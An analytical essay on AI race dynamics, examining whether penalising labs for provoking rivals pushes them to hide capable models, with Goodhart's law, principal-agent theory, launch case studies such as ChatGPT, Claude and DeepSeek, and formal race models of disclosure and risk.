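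At any visibility v, the lab does best by choosing c = (10 + (4 − λ)v) / 5, which gives the first three rows below. In the last row, the judges apply the same penalty of 8 to capability itself.

| Rule | Visibility | Capability | Rivals' reaction | Total for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| Penalty of 8 on the reaction, with visibility held at 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
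| Penalty of 8 on the reaction, with visibility free | 0.2 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 8.5 |
| Penalty of 8 on capability | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

If the lab can't hide anything, the penalty works as the judges intended, and capability falls from 2.8 to 1.2. If it can hide, it cuts visibility by 80% and capability by only about a third. Its record then looks much better than it would without hiding, because rivals' reaction is 0.37 instead of 1.2, but its model is about 50% more capable. A judge who assumed that rivals could see everything would underestimate the model's capability by a factor of five.

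Someone who cares only about racing might be happy with this, because the rivals do react less. The penalty has also reduced capability, compared with no penalty. The judges are wrong if they conclude from the low reaction that the lab has built something weak.

The lab goes quiet only when the penalty λ is greater than 4, the value of attention in this example. Below that, the lab gains more from each unit of visibility than it loses to the penalty, so it stays fully visible and builds a bit less. With a penalty of 2, it chooses a capability of 2.4 and hides nothing. This illustrates the commercial objection with numbers, except that here even a mild penalty reduces capability.

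As the penalty passes 4, the rivals' reaction drops abruptly from about 2 to 0.4, while capability stays at about 2. Raising the penalty further accomplishes little, because it applies to only a fifth of what the lab builds. To get capability down to 1.2, the judges would have to raise the penalty to 24, three times what they would need if the lab couldn't hide what it builds.

Leaks weaken this result but don't eliminate it. Suppose a hidden model has a 50% chance of becoming fully visible after the lab has built it. Average visibility is then at least 0.6. With a penalty of 8, the lab still chooses to be as quiet as it can, builds a model with a capability of 1.52, and produces an average reaction of 0.91. The threshold stays at 4 because a lab that is caught loses only the secrecy. If judges also punished the hiding, so that the lab expected to lose 2 for each unit of capability it concealed,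 the threshold would rise to 6.

The example is simpler than reality in several ways. The switch is abrupt because each extra bit of attention is worth as much as the last. If the first headlines mattered most, a lab would go quiet gradually. The lab in the example also decides only once, whereas a real lab might hide a model this year and need publicity for it next year when it raises money.

### Goodhart's law

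The drop at 4 is an example of Goodhart's law. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in a discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

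Labs usually advertise what they build, so rivals' reactions give a fair idea of how capable a new model is. If people then penalise labs for those reactions, labs have a reason to stop advertising.

British banks did something similar in the 1970s. In *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (1982), the Bank of England reviewed a policy, nicknamed the corset, meant to restrain the growth of money and credit. While it was in force, a bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate had to place an interest-free deposit with the Bank of England. This deposit ranged from 5% of the excess to 50% for the banks that exceeded the limit most. The scheme largely contained the growth of large deposits, but borrowers and lenders shifted some of their business into channels that did not appear on banks' balance sheets. For example, a bank could guarantee a company's short-term debt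 and let someone outside the banking system hold it. After Britain abolished exchange controls in 1979, business could also move overseas, and the authorities ended the scheme in June 1980.

Like that off-the-books lending, a hidden AI model has its effect without appearing in the figures. But the Bank of England, unlike people who judge AI labs, knew about the diverted business and called part of it the "bill leak".

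Manheim and Garrabrant sort cases of Goodhart's law by their causes, and the lab's behaviour fits the one they call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In such cases, a regulator uses a reward or penalty to make someone care about a measure. That person then changes the measure through a factor the regulator overlooked because it had always stayed the same or had been impossible to observe. For AI labs, that factor is visibility, which judges could ignore while every lab wanted as much attention as it could get.

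How much harm this does depends on what the judges want. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. If the goal is to limit capability, the drop at 4 is the weak form, since the reaction falls by 80% and capability doesn't change. If the judges also want to know what labs have built, it becomes the strong form, because they lose most of that information because of the penalty. It could also become the strong form if a clean record attracted recruits and money that let the lab build a more capable model than it otherwise could.

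El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that whether Goodhart's law applies depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that it is more likely to apply if the gap is occasionally enormous. For AI labs, the gap is hidden capability. If every lab hides a little, the labs with the best records will still mostly be those that built less. But if one lab in ten is hiding a huge lead, that lab may have the best record.

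### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have a standard account of what goes wrong when someone pays for one part of a job and can't observe the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect such teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that incentive pay makes people work harder and also directs their attention towards some duties and away from others.

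If the worker doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task reduces to:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured task. The fraction is how much of the unmeasured task the worker drops for each extra unit of the measured one. Suppose reducing rivals' reactions by one unit is worth 8 to society, a unit of openness is worth 10, and a lab gives up half a unit of openness for each unit of reduction. The best reward is then 8 − (10 × ½) = 3, far less than the 8 a judge would choose by looking at racing alone. If openness were valuable enough, the best reward would be negative.

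Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in an extreme case there should be no incentive at all. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finished on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed. One could argue in the same way that if society can't manage AI safely without knowing what labs have built, nobody should reward labs for provoking little reaction from rivals.

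Removing the penalty entirely would go too far. The proof assumes that a builder paid a fixed price is willing to do a reasonable amount of both kinds of work. That assumption doesn't hold for an AI lab, because customers and investors will reward it for capability whatever its judges do. In the numerical illustration, removing the penalty returns capability to 2.8. A moderate penalty of just under 4 works better, because the lab then builds a model with a capability of about 2 and hides nothing. Doubling that penalty reduces capability only to 1.84, and the lab hides 80% of it from the judges.

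Tampering with a measure is also different from neglecting an unmeasured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to statewide tests. A lab that hides a model to keep its rivals calm falls between that teacher and one who merely teaches to the test. The lab has actually reduced its rivals' reaction, as the judges wanted, but it has also made that reaction a worse guide to capability. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that when people can waste effort on manipulating a measure, the employer should weigh that loss against the genuine work the incentive produces.

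### Has any lab done this?

No public evidence shows that a lab has hidden a strong model to get a better judgement from people who apply the effect-based criterion. The argument is a prediction about what labs would do under enough pressure.

The closest example is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back Claude. NDTV reported that Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic had already trained the model and kept it for internal safety research, so it responded to this worry by withholding the model rather than by building less. In *Core views*, the company said that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed, which implies that Claude had been ahead. It also said that it rarely published its capabilities research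 because it did not want to speed up progress. So a lab did keep quiet because of the effect it expected to have on others.

But Anthropic's motive seems to have been the one the criterion's supporters would hope for. The public couldn't praise the company for withholding a model it had never heard of, and Anthropic gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT. Concern about a race wasn't the only reason. At an earlier Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the release by roughly six months partly because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. These are a chief executive's recollections of a decision that now reflects well on his company, so they may make its reasons sound tidier than they were. They still fit a lab applying the test to itself better than one seeking outside approval.

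Later releases suggest that outside pressure has been too weak to push labs into concealment. Anthropic probably has more to lose from a reputation for racing than any other lab, yet it publicised both Claude 3 and Mythos. In terms of the illustration, labs still seem to gain more from attention than they lose from the penalty.

However, the public record would look much the same if a few labs had successfully hidden models. Better evidence would be an internal message in which managers discuss criticism over racing and decide to keep quiet about a finished model. Another example would be a lab that started publishing less after such criticism while its private models kept improving at the same rate, but this would be hard for outsiders to recognise without knowing about those models.

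## Whether quiet launches slow competitors down

Even a lab that keeps quiet for selfish reasons does some good if its silence slows competitors down. OpenAI tried to estimate that effect before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Most of the other evidence comes from models that drew much more or much less attention than their capabilities seemed to justify.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* defined "acceleration risk" to cover the spread of bad norms, the earlier arrival of more powerful AI, and racing that lowers safety standards. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching GPT-4.

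OpenAI also recruited forecasters based on their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changing the launch's timing, its communications strategy or the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter communications strategy than the one used for GPT-3.

OpenAI added that, judging by its recent launches, quiet communications can have a limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It didn't name those launches, but it almost certainly meant ChatGPT, which was then less than four months old.

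The card doesn't give the number of forecasters, the indicators they used, or the size of any effect, so another six months of waiting might have held rivals back by five months or by five days. OpenAI didn't explain why it decided against waiting. It called its forecasting "still experimental", and it doesn't appear to have published any comparison of the predictions with what happened.

Publishing the forecasts would have helped only up to a point. Suppose the forecasters gave Google a 60% chance of launching a competing chatbot by the summer if OpenAI publicized GPT-4 heavily, and a 45% chance if it didn't. OpenAI could launch GPT-4 only once, so one of those forecasts could never be checked. If OpenAI publicized it heavily and Google then launched, that single result would hardly show whether 60% was a better estimate than 45%, because it would take dozens of launches to tell.

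OpenAI studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competitors' products in other countries. A modest announcement would do little to prevent that, because people can hear about a useful product from its users.

### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview" when it launched the chatbot in November 2022. According to the Atlantic article that Willison quoted, the phrase became a joke inside the company, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

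Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's customers were already using other GPT-3.5 models through the API. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a machine-written summary of an interview with the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, describes earlier models that could follow plain instructions. It also mentions Meena and LaMDA, two chatbots that Google had built more for entertaining conversation than for practical tasks such as rewriting code. Google therefore already knew that a conversational model was possible.

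Google reacted strongly anyway. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 study by the Georgetown policy centre CSET on making intentions about AI believable, reports that ChatGPT created a sense of urgency inside big technology companies and that competitors tried to speed up or get around their safety and ethics reviews. Google created a "green lane" that let some products through review faster, and it announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. The green lane is better evidence of harm than Bard's launch date.

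The big change with ChatGPT was ease of use, since anyone could open a web page and type a question without paying or writing code. OpenAI barely promoted it, but it gained a million users in five days, and they spread the word. Google also learned from their response that huge numbers of people wanted this kind of product, which it couldn't have learned from its own laboratories. A lab that offers a product to everyone can't hide the product's popularity, even if it keeps its benchmark scores private.

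So a low-key launch isn't enough to prevent a rush. The forecasters could still have been right that quiet launches reduce acceleration, since a bigger launch might have alarmed Google even more. But ChatGPT spread so quickly that a press event would probably have brought Google's reaction forward by only a few days.

ChatGPT also made OpenAI's later attempt to show restraint less effective. According to CSET, researchers received the GPT-4 system card well, but ChatGPT had overshadowed it, so it did less to convince a wider audience that OpenAI was committed to safety. OpenAI hadn't published comparable safety tests for ChatGPT, presumably because so many customers were already using GPT-3.5.

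### What Anthropic's delay bought

CSET contrasted ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in 2022, and treated the delay as a costly signal. A costly signal is a statement or action that is believable because the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or political standing, for failing to follow through. CSET distinguished four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
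- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building a testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, such as the continuing expense of letting others verify a system.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time.

CSET classed the Claude delay as an installment cost because Anthropic accepted the loss of future revenue. It argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET study, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so this was praise for a competitor.

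Amodei has said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because it delayed releasing Claude, according to Tech Newsday. That loss makes the company's concern about racing more believable. Anthropic didn't explain its decision publicly until 2023, when the rush was well under way. The explanation may have earned the company some trust, but it came too late to calm rivals in 2022. OpenAI had heard rumours of Claude that year and reportedly hurried to release ChatGPT.

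Whether the delay slowed the field depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022 and it had caused the same rush that ChatGPT did, the rush would have begun about three months earlier. Three months probably overstates the delay's effect, since a small startup might not have attracted a million users as quickly as OpenAI did.

If Anthropic had instead never built Claude, there would have been no rumours about it, and ChatGPT might have arrived about three and a half months later, since OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chatbot in March 2023. On these assumptions, withholding Claude was better than releasing it but worse than not building it, and the months lost to rumours roughly cancel the months gained by waiting. These rough figures show why "Anthropic delayed the race" and "Anthropic started the race" can both sound reasonable.

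Competitors also showed no sign of copying Anthropic's restraint. Claude and GPT-4 both came out in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic launched Claude 3 with so much publicity that people accused it of racing.

### DeepSeek before and after its app

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the technical report on its V3 model on December 27, 2024. It put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compared this with estimates of about $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's claims. The V3 report drew little attention outside the field.

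On January 20, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that works through problems step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Anyone could download and reuse R1.

Even then, the public took another week to notice. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of how discussion of R1 spread, noted that machine-learning specialists paid attention immediately. The wider reaction peaked around January 27, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value. The training cost that alarmed investors had been public for a month, but Taboga found that share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after data on the app's popularity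 and outside analyses had circulated.

Rival labs noticed sooner. Amodei told ChinaTalk soon afterwards that Anthropic had for over a year regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable developer in China. He explained that R1 "blew up on social media" but was only a second stage on top of V3, and he thought people who had missed the earlier steps were overreacting. Still, he said the reaction had led him to write an essay about restricting chip exports to China. Publicity can therefore change what the head of a lab does even when he learns little from it about his competitor.

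DeepSeek's two releases offer a rough way to tell whether labs respond to what they know or to public attention. Rivals should have changed their plans soon after December 27 if knowledge was enough, or at the end of January if they needed pressure from customers and investors. The visible reactions came at the end of January. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI had cut its prices twice within days, and described the release of OpenAI's o3-mini model on January 31 as a response.

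The o3-mini example is weak because OpenAI had previewed the model in December and already planned to release it around the end of January. Altman's public promise after R1 that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" is a better example, though he didn't say which releases or how much earlier they would come. Labs may also have changed their plans privately in December.

V3 shows that the public can ignore a strong model for weeks, even when its maker publishes the details. An American lab probably couldn't count on that, because few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek at the time, whereas reporters cover almost anything OpenAI launches.

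By July 2026, a Chinese lab couldn't count on a slow reaction either. Markets reacted almost immediately when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that month. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 1.5%, as it had after the earlier model's release. Other important news came out in both periods, so Taboga did not try to isolate the effect of either model. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 and Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash.

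Some commentators suspect that American labs keep finished models in reserve for such occasions. Taboga found the sequence consistent with this but knew of no public evidence that confirms it. Nobody builds a frontier model from scratch in a few days, so if K3 hurried those launches at all, it probably shortened the last steps before release rather than the months of training.

### Capability, ease of use and publicity

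| Model | Capability | Ease of use | Publicity | Reaction of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A modest step beyond models already on sale | A free website that anyone could use | Little from OpenAI, a great deal from users | Google sped up its reviews and announced Bard |
| The first Claude, in 2022 | Ahead of public models | No public access | Rumours only | OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT |
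| DeepSeek V3 | Strong, with a low reported training cost | Free to download, but without a hit app | Mostly among specialists | None visible at the time |
| DeepSeek R1 | About equal to o1 in mathematics and science | A popular app and a very low price | Specialists at once, everyone else a week later | OpenAI cut prices and promised earlier releases |

ChatGPT is the best evidence that rivals will hurry even without a jump in capability. The first Claude suggests that publicity isn't necessary either, if a rival hears enough privately and has a product nearly ready. R1 is harder to interpret because it was more capable than V3, came with a popular app and got far more attention, all within a month.

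In both cases that caused a public sensation, the publicity came after people found the product easy to use. Toning down the announcement therefore does little to reduce attention when a lab releases a convenient product to everyone. The lab could reduce attention more by limiting access to the model or offering it only in a form that suits programmers, but it would then give up customers.

Going by these cases, a modest announcement might delay competitors by days or weeks, and withholding a model altogether might delay them by a few months. Four cases are too few to give those estimates much weight. People also remember these cases because something dramatic happened, so quiet launches that did keep rivals calm may be missing from the record.

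### What would have happened anyway

A launch doesn't necessarily cause the competing products that follow it. *DeepSeek* (2025), a technical survey of DeepSeek's models, states that ChatGPT spurred competing products including Gemini, Claude, Llama and Mistral. But Anthropic had trained a Claude model months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT at most affected when and how the company offered Claude to the public. Google had also been building chatbots for years.

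Labs keep their release schedules private, and those schedules can slip for reasons unrelated to competitors. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had used its authority to delay models, according to Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026). If a competitor had launched something quietly just before one of those delays, an outsider who saw only the dates might have attributed the delay to the quiet launch instead of the committee.

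Labs also tend to hold big events for models they expect to impress people and publish a short post for the rest. If rivals react less to the short posts, this may be because the models were less impressive. A fair comparison would need models of similar capability that labs launched with different amounts of publicity, and there aren't many such pairs.

A delay can also postpone a rush without making it smaller. If OpenAI had waited until March 2023 to launch a chatbot and based it on GPT-4, Google would have had a few more calm months, followed by a bigger shock. Those months would have been valuable if Google had used them for safety work but less so if it had just panicked later, so the length of a delay isn't enough to measure its value.

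### Signs that a rival has slowed down

Release dates are the easiest sign to collect. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship releases from seven labs. There were 8 in 2023, on average 38 days apart, and 24 in 2025, two weeks apart. The first half of 2026 brought 23, or about one every eight days. This is one writer's count, and it shows how fast the whole field is releasing models but not why. More labs, more money and better tools would all shorten the gaps even if labs ignored one another. The count does mean that any slowing from quiet launches has been much too small to offset whatever is speeding releases up.

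Counting releases takes some care. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) estimated how often labs release models from Epoch AI's records of benchmark scores, using eight labs and 24 benchmarks. It left out tests on which the best models had little room to improve, and leaderboards that fill up with minor variants, because variants come out far more often than flagship models.

A model can have several release dates. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when the lab announces a model, when people can use it online, when they can download it, and when particular groups start using it. The largest version of GPT-2 became downloadable 264 days after its announcement, and Kimi K3 became downloadable after 11 days. Announcement dates alone would not show this difference.

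Spending is a slower and noisier sign of how rivals react. Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025, after R1 came out, as many investors thought that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. The fall was a bad guide to what labs would do: Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. This doesn't show that R1 caused the later spending, since labs had many other reasons to buy chips.

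It would be more useful to know what a lab reallocated in response to a particular competitor, since such a shift might never show up in its total spending. On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to employees and put more resources into improving ChatGPT because of threats from Google and others. Palazzolo and Woo (2025), in The Information's *OpenAI CEO Declares ‘Code Red’ to Combat Threats to ChatGPT*, reported that he planned to delay other projects, such as advertising. A delay to advertising matters much less to people worried about racing than a cut in safety work would.

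Testing time is the measure closest to the harm. For each model, a judge would want to know when the lab finished training it, when testers got access, and when customers did. It would be good evidence that quiet launches help if rivals tested their next models for the usual time after a quiet launch, but for less time after a big launch of an equally strong model. But labs rarely publish all the dates. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its six months of testing for GPT-4, and Google did little to publicize its green lane.

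### Recent studies of timing and competition

No published study seems to have compared quiet and loud launches of similar frontier models, but several recent ones deal with parts of the question. *Racing to Release* (2026) studied people who modify existing open models and share the results on the website Hugging Face. Later versions tended to get fewer likes than earlier ones, even after the study accounted for differences in the models' potential. Developers who want recognition therefore have a reason to hurry. The same pressure may exist at frontier labs, but likes are weak evidence of how labs behave when billions of dollars in revenue are at stake.

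Publicity may also affect competitors through the stock market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined share prices around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In the days around these releases, companies whose shares are more sensitive to AI did better than those whose shares are less sensitive. If each prominent release makes investors keener on AI in general, rivals may find it easier to raise money afterwards. That counts against the argument that publicizing a strong model discourages investment by making the market look crowded. But a few days of share prices can't show whether anyone built a model sooner.

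Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested reactions to a rival more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They had 338 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe development also brought a higher immediate payoff, but it increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

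The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to copy their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, an opponent's unsafe move raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 80%. People who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks than people who were ahead, but that result was less reliable. Because the researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions failed, someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the results.

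If real labs behave the same way, keeping quiet about a lead could help, because a rival that doesn't know it is behind has less reason to cut corners. But players in the experiment were also more likely to switch to safe development after seeing an opponent play safe, and a lab that hides everything can't reassure its rivals this way. Secrecy can also undermine agreements. In the formal model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer delay before capability becomes visible makes breaking a joint slowdown more tempting. Players in the experiment always learned what their opponents had done. An inexpensive way to test the case for quiet launches would be to repeat the experiment with some players hiding their progress and others hiding only how safely they were playing.

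## When hidden capability makes a race safer or more dangerous

Nobody seems to have run that version of the experiment, but researchers have modeled mathematically how competitors should behave when they can't see each other's progress. Their answers conflict, mainly because they assume different things about how close the race is and what rivals believe about each other's hidden progress.

### A race that the highest score wins

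The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these rules:

1. Each team gets a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions hold it back. The team with the highest score wins.
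4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one just by skipping precautions.

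Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

### Two teams, three states of knowledge

Take two teams with an enmity e of 1 and a µ of 2, and suppose at first that neither knows any capabilities. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it already had an even chance of winning, and the extra risk of ε in that case means it loses ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e), which is 1 here, so both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

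A team that knows only its own capability can choose its safety level accordingly. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to cut corners, while a weak team has more. In equilibrium, each team's safety level is c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where c is the team's capability and e is the enmity between teams. When enmity is 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

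If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one has to worry about how far the weaker one will go. With an enmity of 1, the weaker team would rather win with hardly any precautions than lose, so its score could be as high as its full capability. The stronger team can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. (For other levels of enmity, the limit is the lead divided by e.)

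The table applies these rules to three pairs of teams and gives the average over all possible pairs.

| Capabilities | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.2 | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A frontier lab can't reach the 0% risk by keeping quiet, because that requires teams not to know their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this state, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build, but labs can now measure their own models against benchmarks. Secrecy can at most leave each lab knowing only its own capability, which in this example reduces the average risk from 42% to 33%.

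### Why knowing more can be worse

The team with a capability of 1.6 chooses a safety level of 0.8 when it knows only that it is strong. When it sees a rival close behind at 1.2, it halves that level to 0.4. The team at 1.8 raises its safety level to the maximum when it sees that its rival is far behind. Whether disclosure makes the race safer on average therefore depends on how often the teams are close in capability.

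Teams that know only their own capability take big risks when they are weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. Teams that know both capabilities take big risks whenever the two are close, even if both teams are strong. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks much faster than the chance that their capabilities are close. With a µ of 10, the average risk is 1.3% if teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if they know both.

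Disclosure lowers the risk when enmity is lower and cutting corners matters a lot. With e and µ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they also know each other's. Lower enmity alone isn't enough. If e stays at 0.5 but µ is 2, so that cutting corners matters less, disclosure raises the risk from 19% to 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy can interfere with building trust. In their formulas, two teams with a µ of 2 and an enmity of 0.5 face a 23% risk if they know both teams' capabilities. If they become secretive and this raises their enmity to 1, the risk rises to 33%. They would have been safer staying open, even though secrecy reduces the risk at either level of enmity.

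With more teams, secrecy can matter less. If five teams compete with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the risk is about 67% whether they know everyone's capability or only their own. A team facing four unseen rivals has good reason to assume one of them is close. The model compares races in which every team hides its capability with races in which none does, so it doesn't cover a single lab that goes quiet while the others keep publishing.

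### How much luck changes the result

In that model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and made the first state's chance of winning

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. They called m the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by 0.4 wins 69% of the time if m is 2 and 98% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

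In one worked case, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, disclosure lowers the risk of disaster when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. When m is high, a tiny lead settles the race, so two states that know they are almost equally capable have a strong reason to cut corners. As m falls, luck matters more and cutting corners gains them much less, so they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because most of their risk comes from weak competitors that were taking risks anyway. When m is close to 0, cutting corners gains nobody anything, and every state takes full precautions whatever it knows.

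Disclosure raises risk when enmity is high and a small lead nearly decides the race, and lowers it when the outcome is more uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most in new fields. They expect a small lead to be nearly decisive in the final stages of a race, or when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Early in the race for the atomic bomb, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the Americans could forecast accurately how long the work would take.

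Frontier AI doesn't clearly fit either description. Labs have spent years improving the same broad kind of model, which suggests high decisiveness. But the leading model changes often, and companies that fall behind usually stay in business and try again, so a lead in AI is less final than a victory in the race models. Several labs also train and release powerful AI models, so the harm doesn't come only from a single winner. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous whatever the states knew, because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution.

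They illustrated the model with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the race was close, and the country hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to build their own. Where the gap is visibly huge, as it is with most nuclear powers' stockpiles, countries such as Argentina and Brazil have not tried to catch up. These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it, since South Africa's neighbours, for example, might have been unable to build a bomb even if they had known.

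A large gap does not always make the trailing side more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the two sides are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of that work found that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. Revealing a big lead might therefore persuade a friendly rival to be careful but a hostile one to take more risks.

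### Overestimates and the missile gap

In the models so far, competitors may be uncertain but aren't systematically wrong, and mistakes can matter more than uncertainty. In the earlier two-team race with an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 1.6 can safely take full precautions if its rival has only 0.4. But if the leader wrongly believes that the rival is at 1.4, it will lower its safety level to 0.2, and the risk of disaster will rise from 0% to 80%.

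An underestimate can have the opposite effect and make the race safer. Suppose the quiet rival's capability is 1.4, but the leader believes it is 0.4 and takes full precautions, which gives the leader a score of 0.6. If the rival knows about the mistake, it can win with a safety level just under 0.8. The risk is then about 20%, whereas it would have been 80% if both sides had known the truth.

Overestimates of the Soviet arsenal helped drive the American missile programme in the late 1950s. In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Soviet Union kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, the Soviet Union had 4 of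 these missiles and the United States had 40.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing their true capabilities. That is plausible for the first few years. But the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, mostly after discovering that it had overestimated Soviet capabilities, so the overestimates can't explain the whole build-up.

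Khrushchev publicly made alarming claims while withholding the evidence needed to check them. An AI lab would do something similar if its executives hinted at an astonishing internal model without publishing any results. Rivals would worry but have too little information to discover that their worry was exaggerated.

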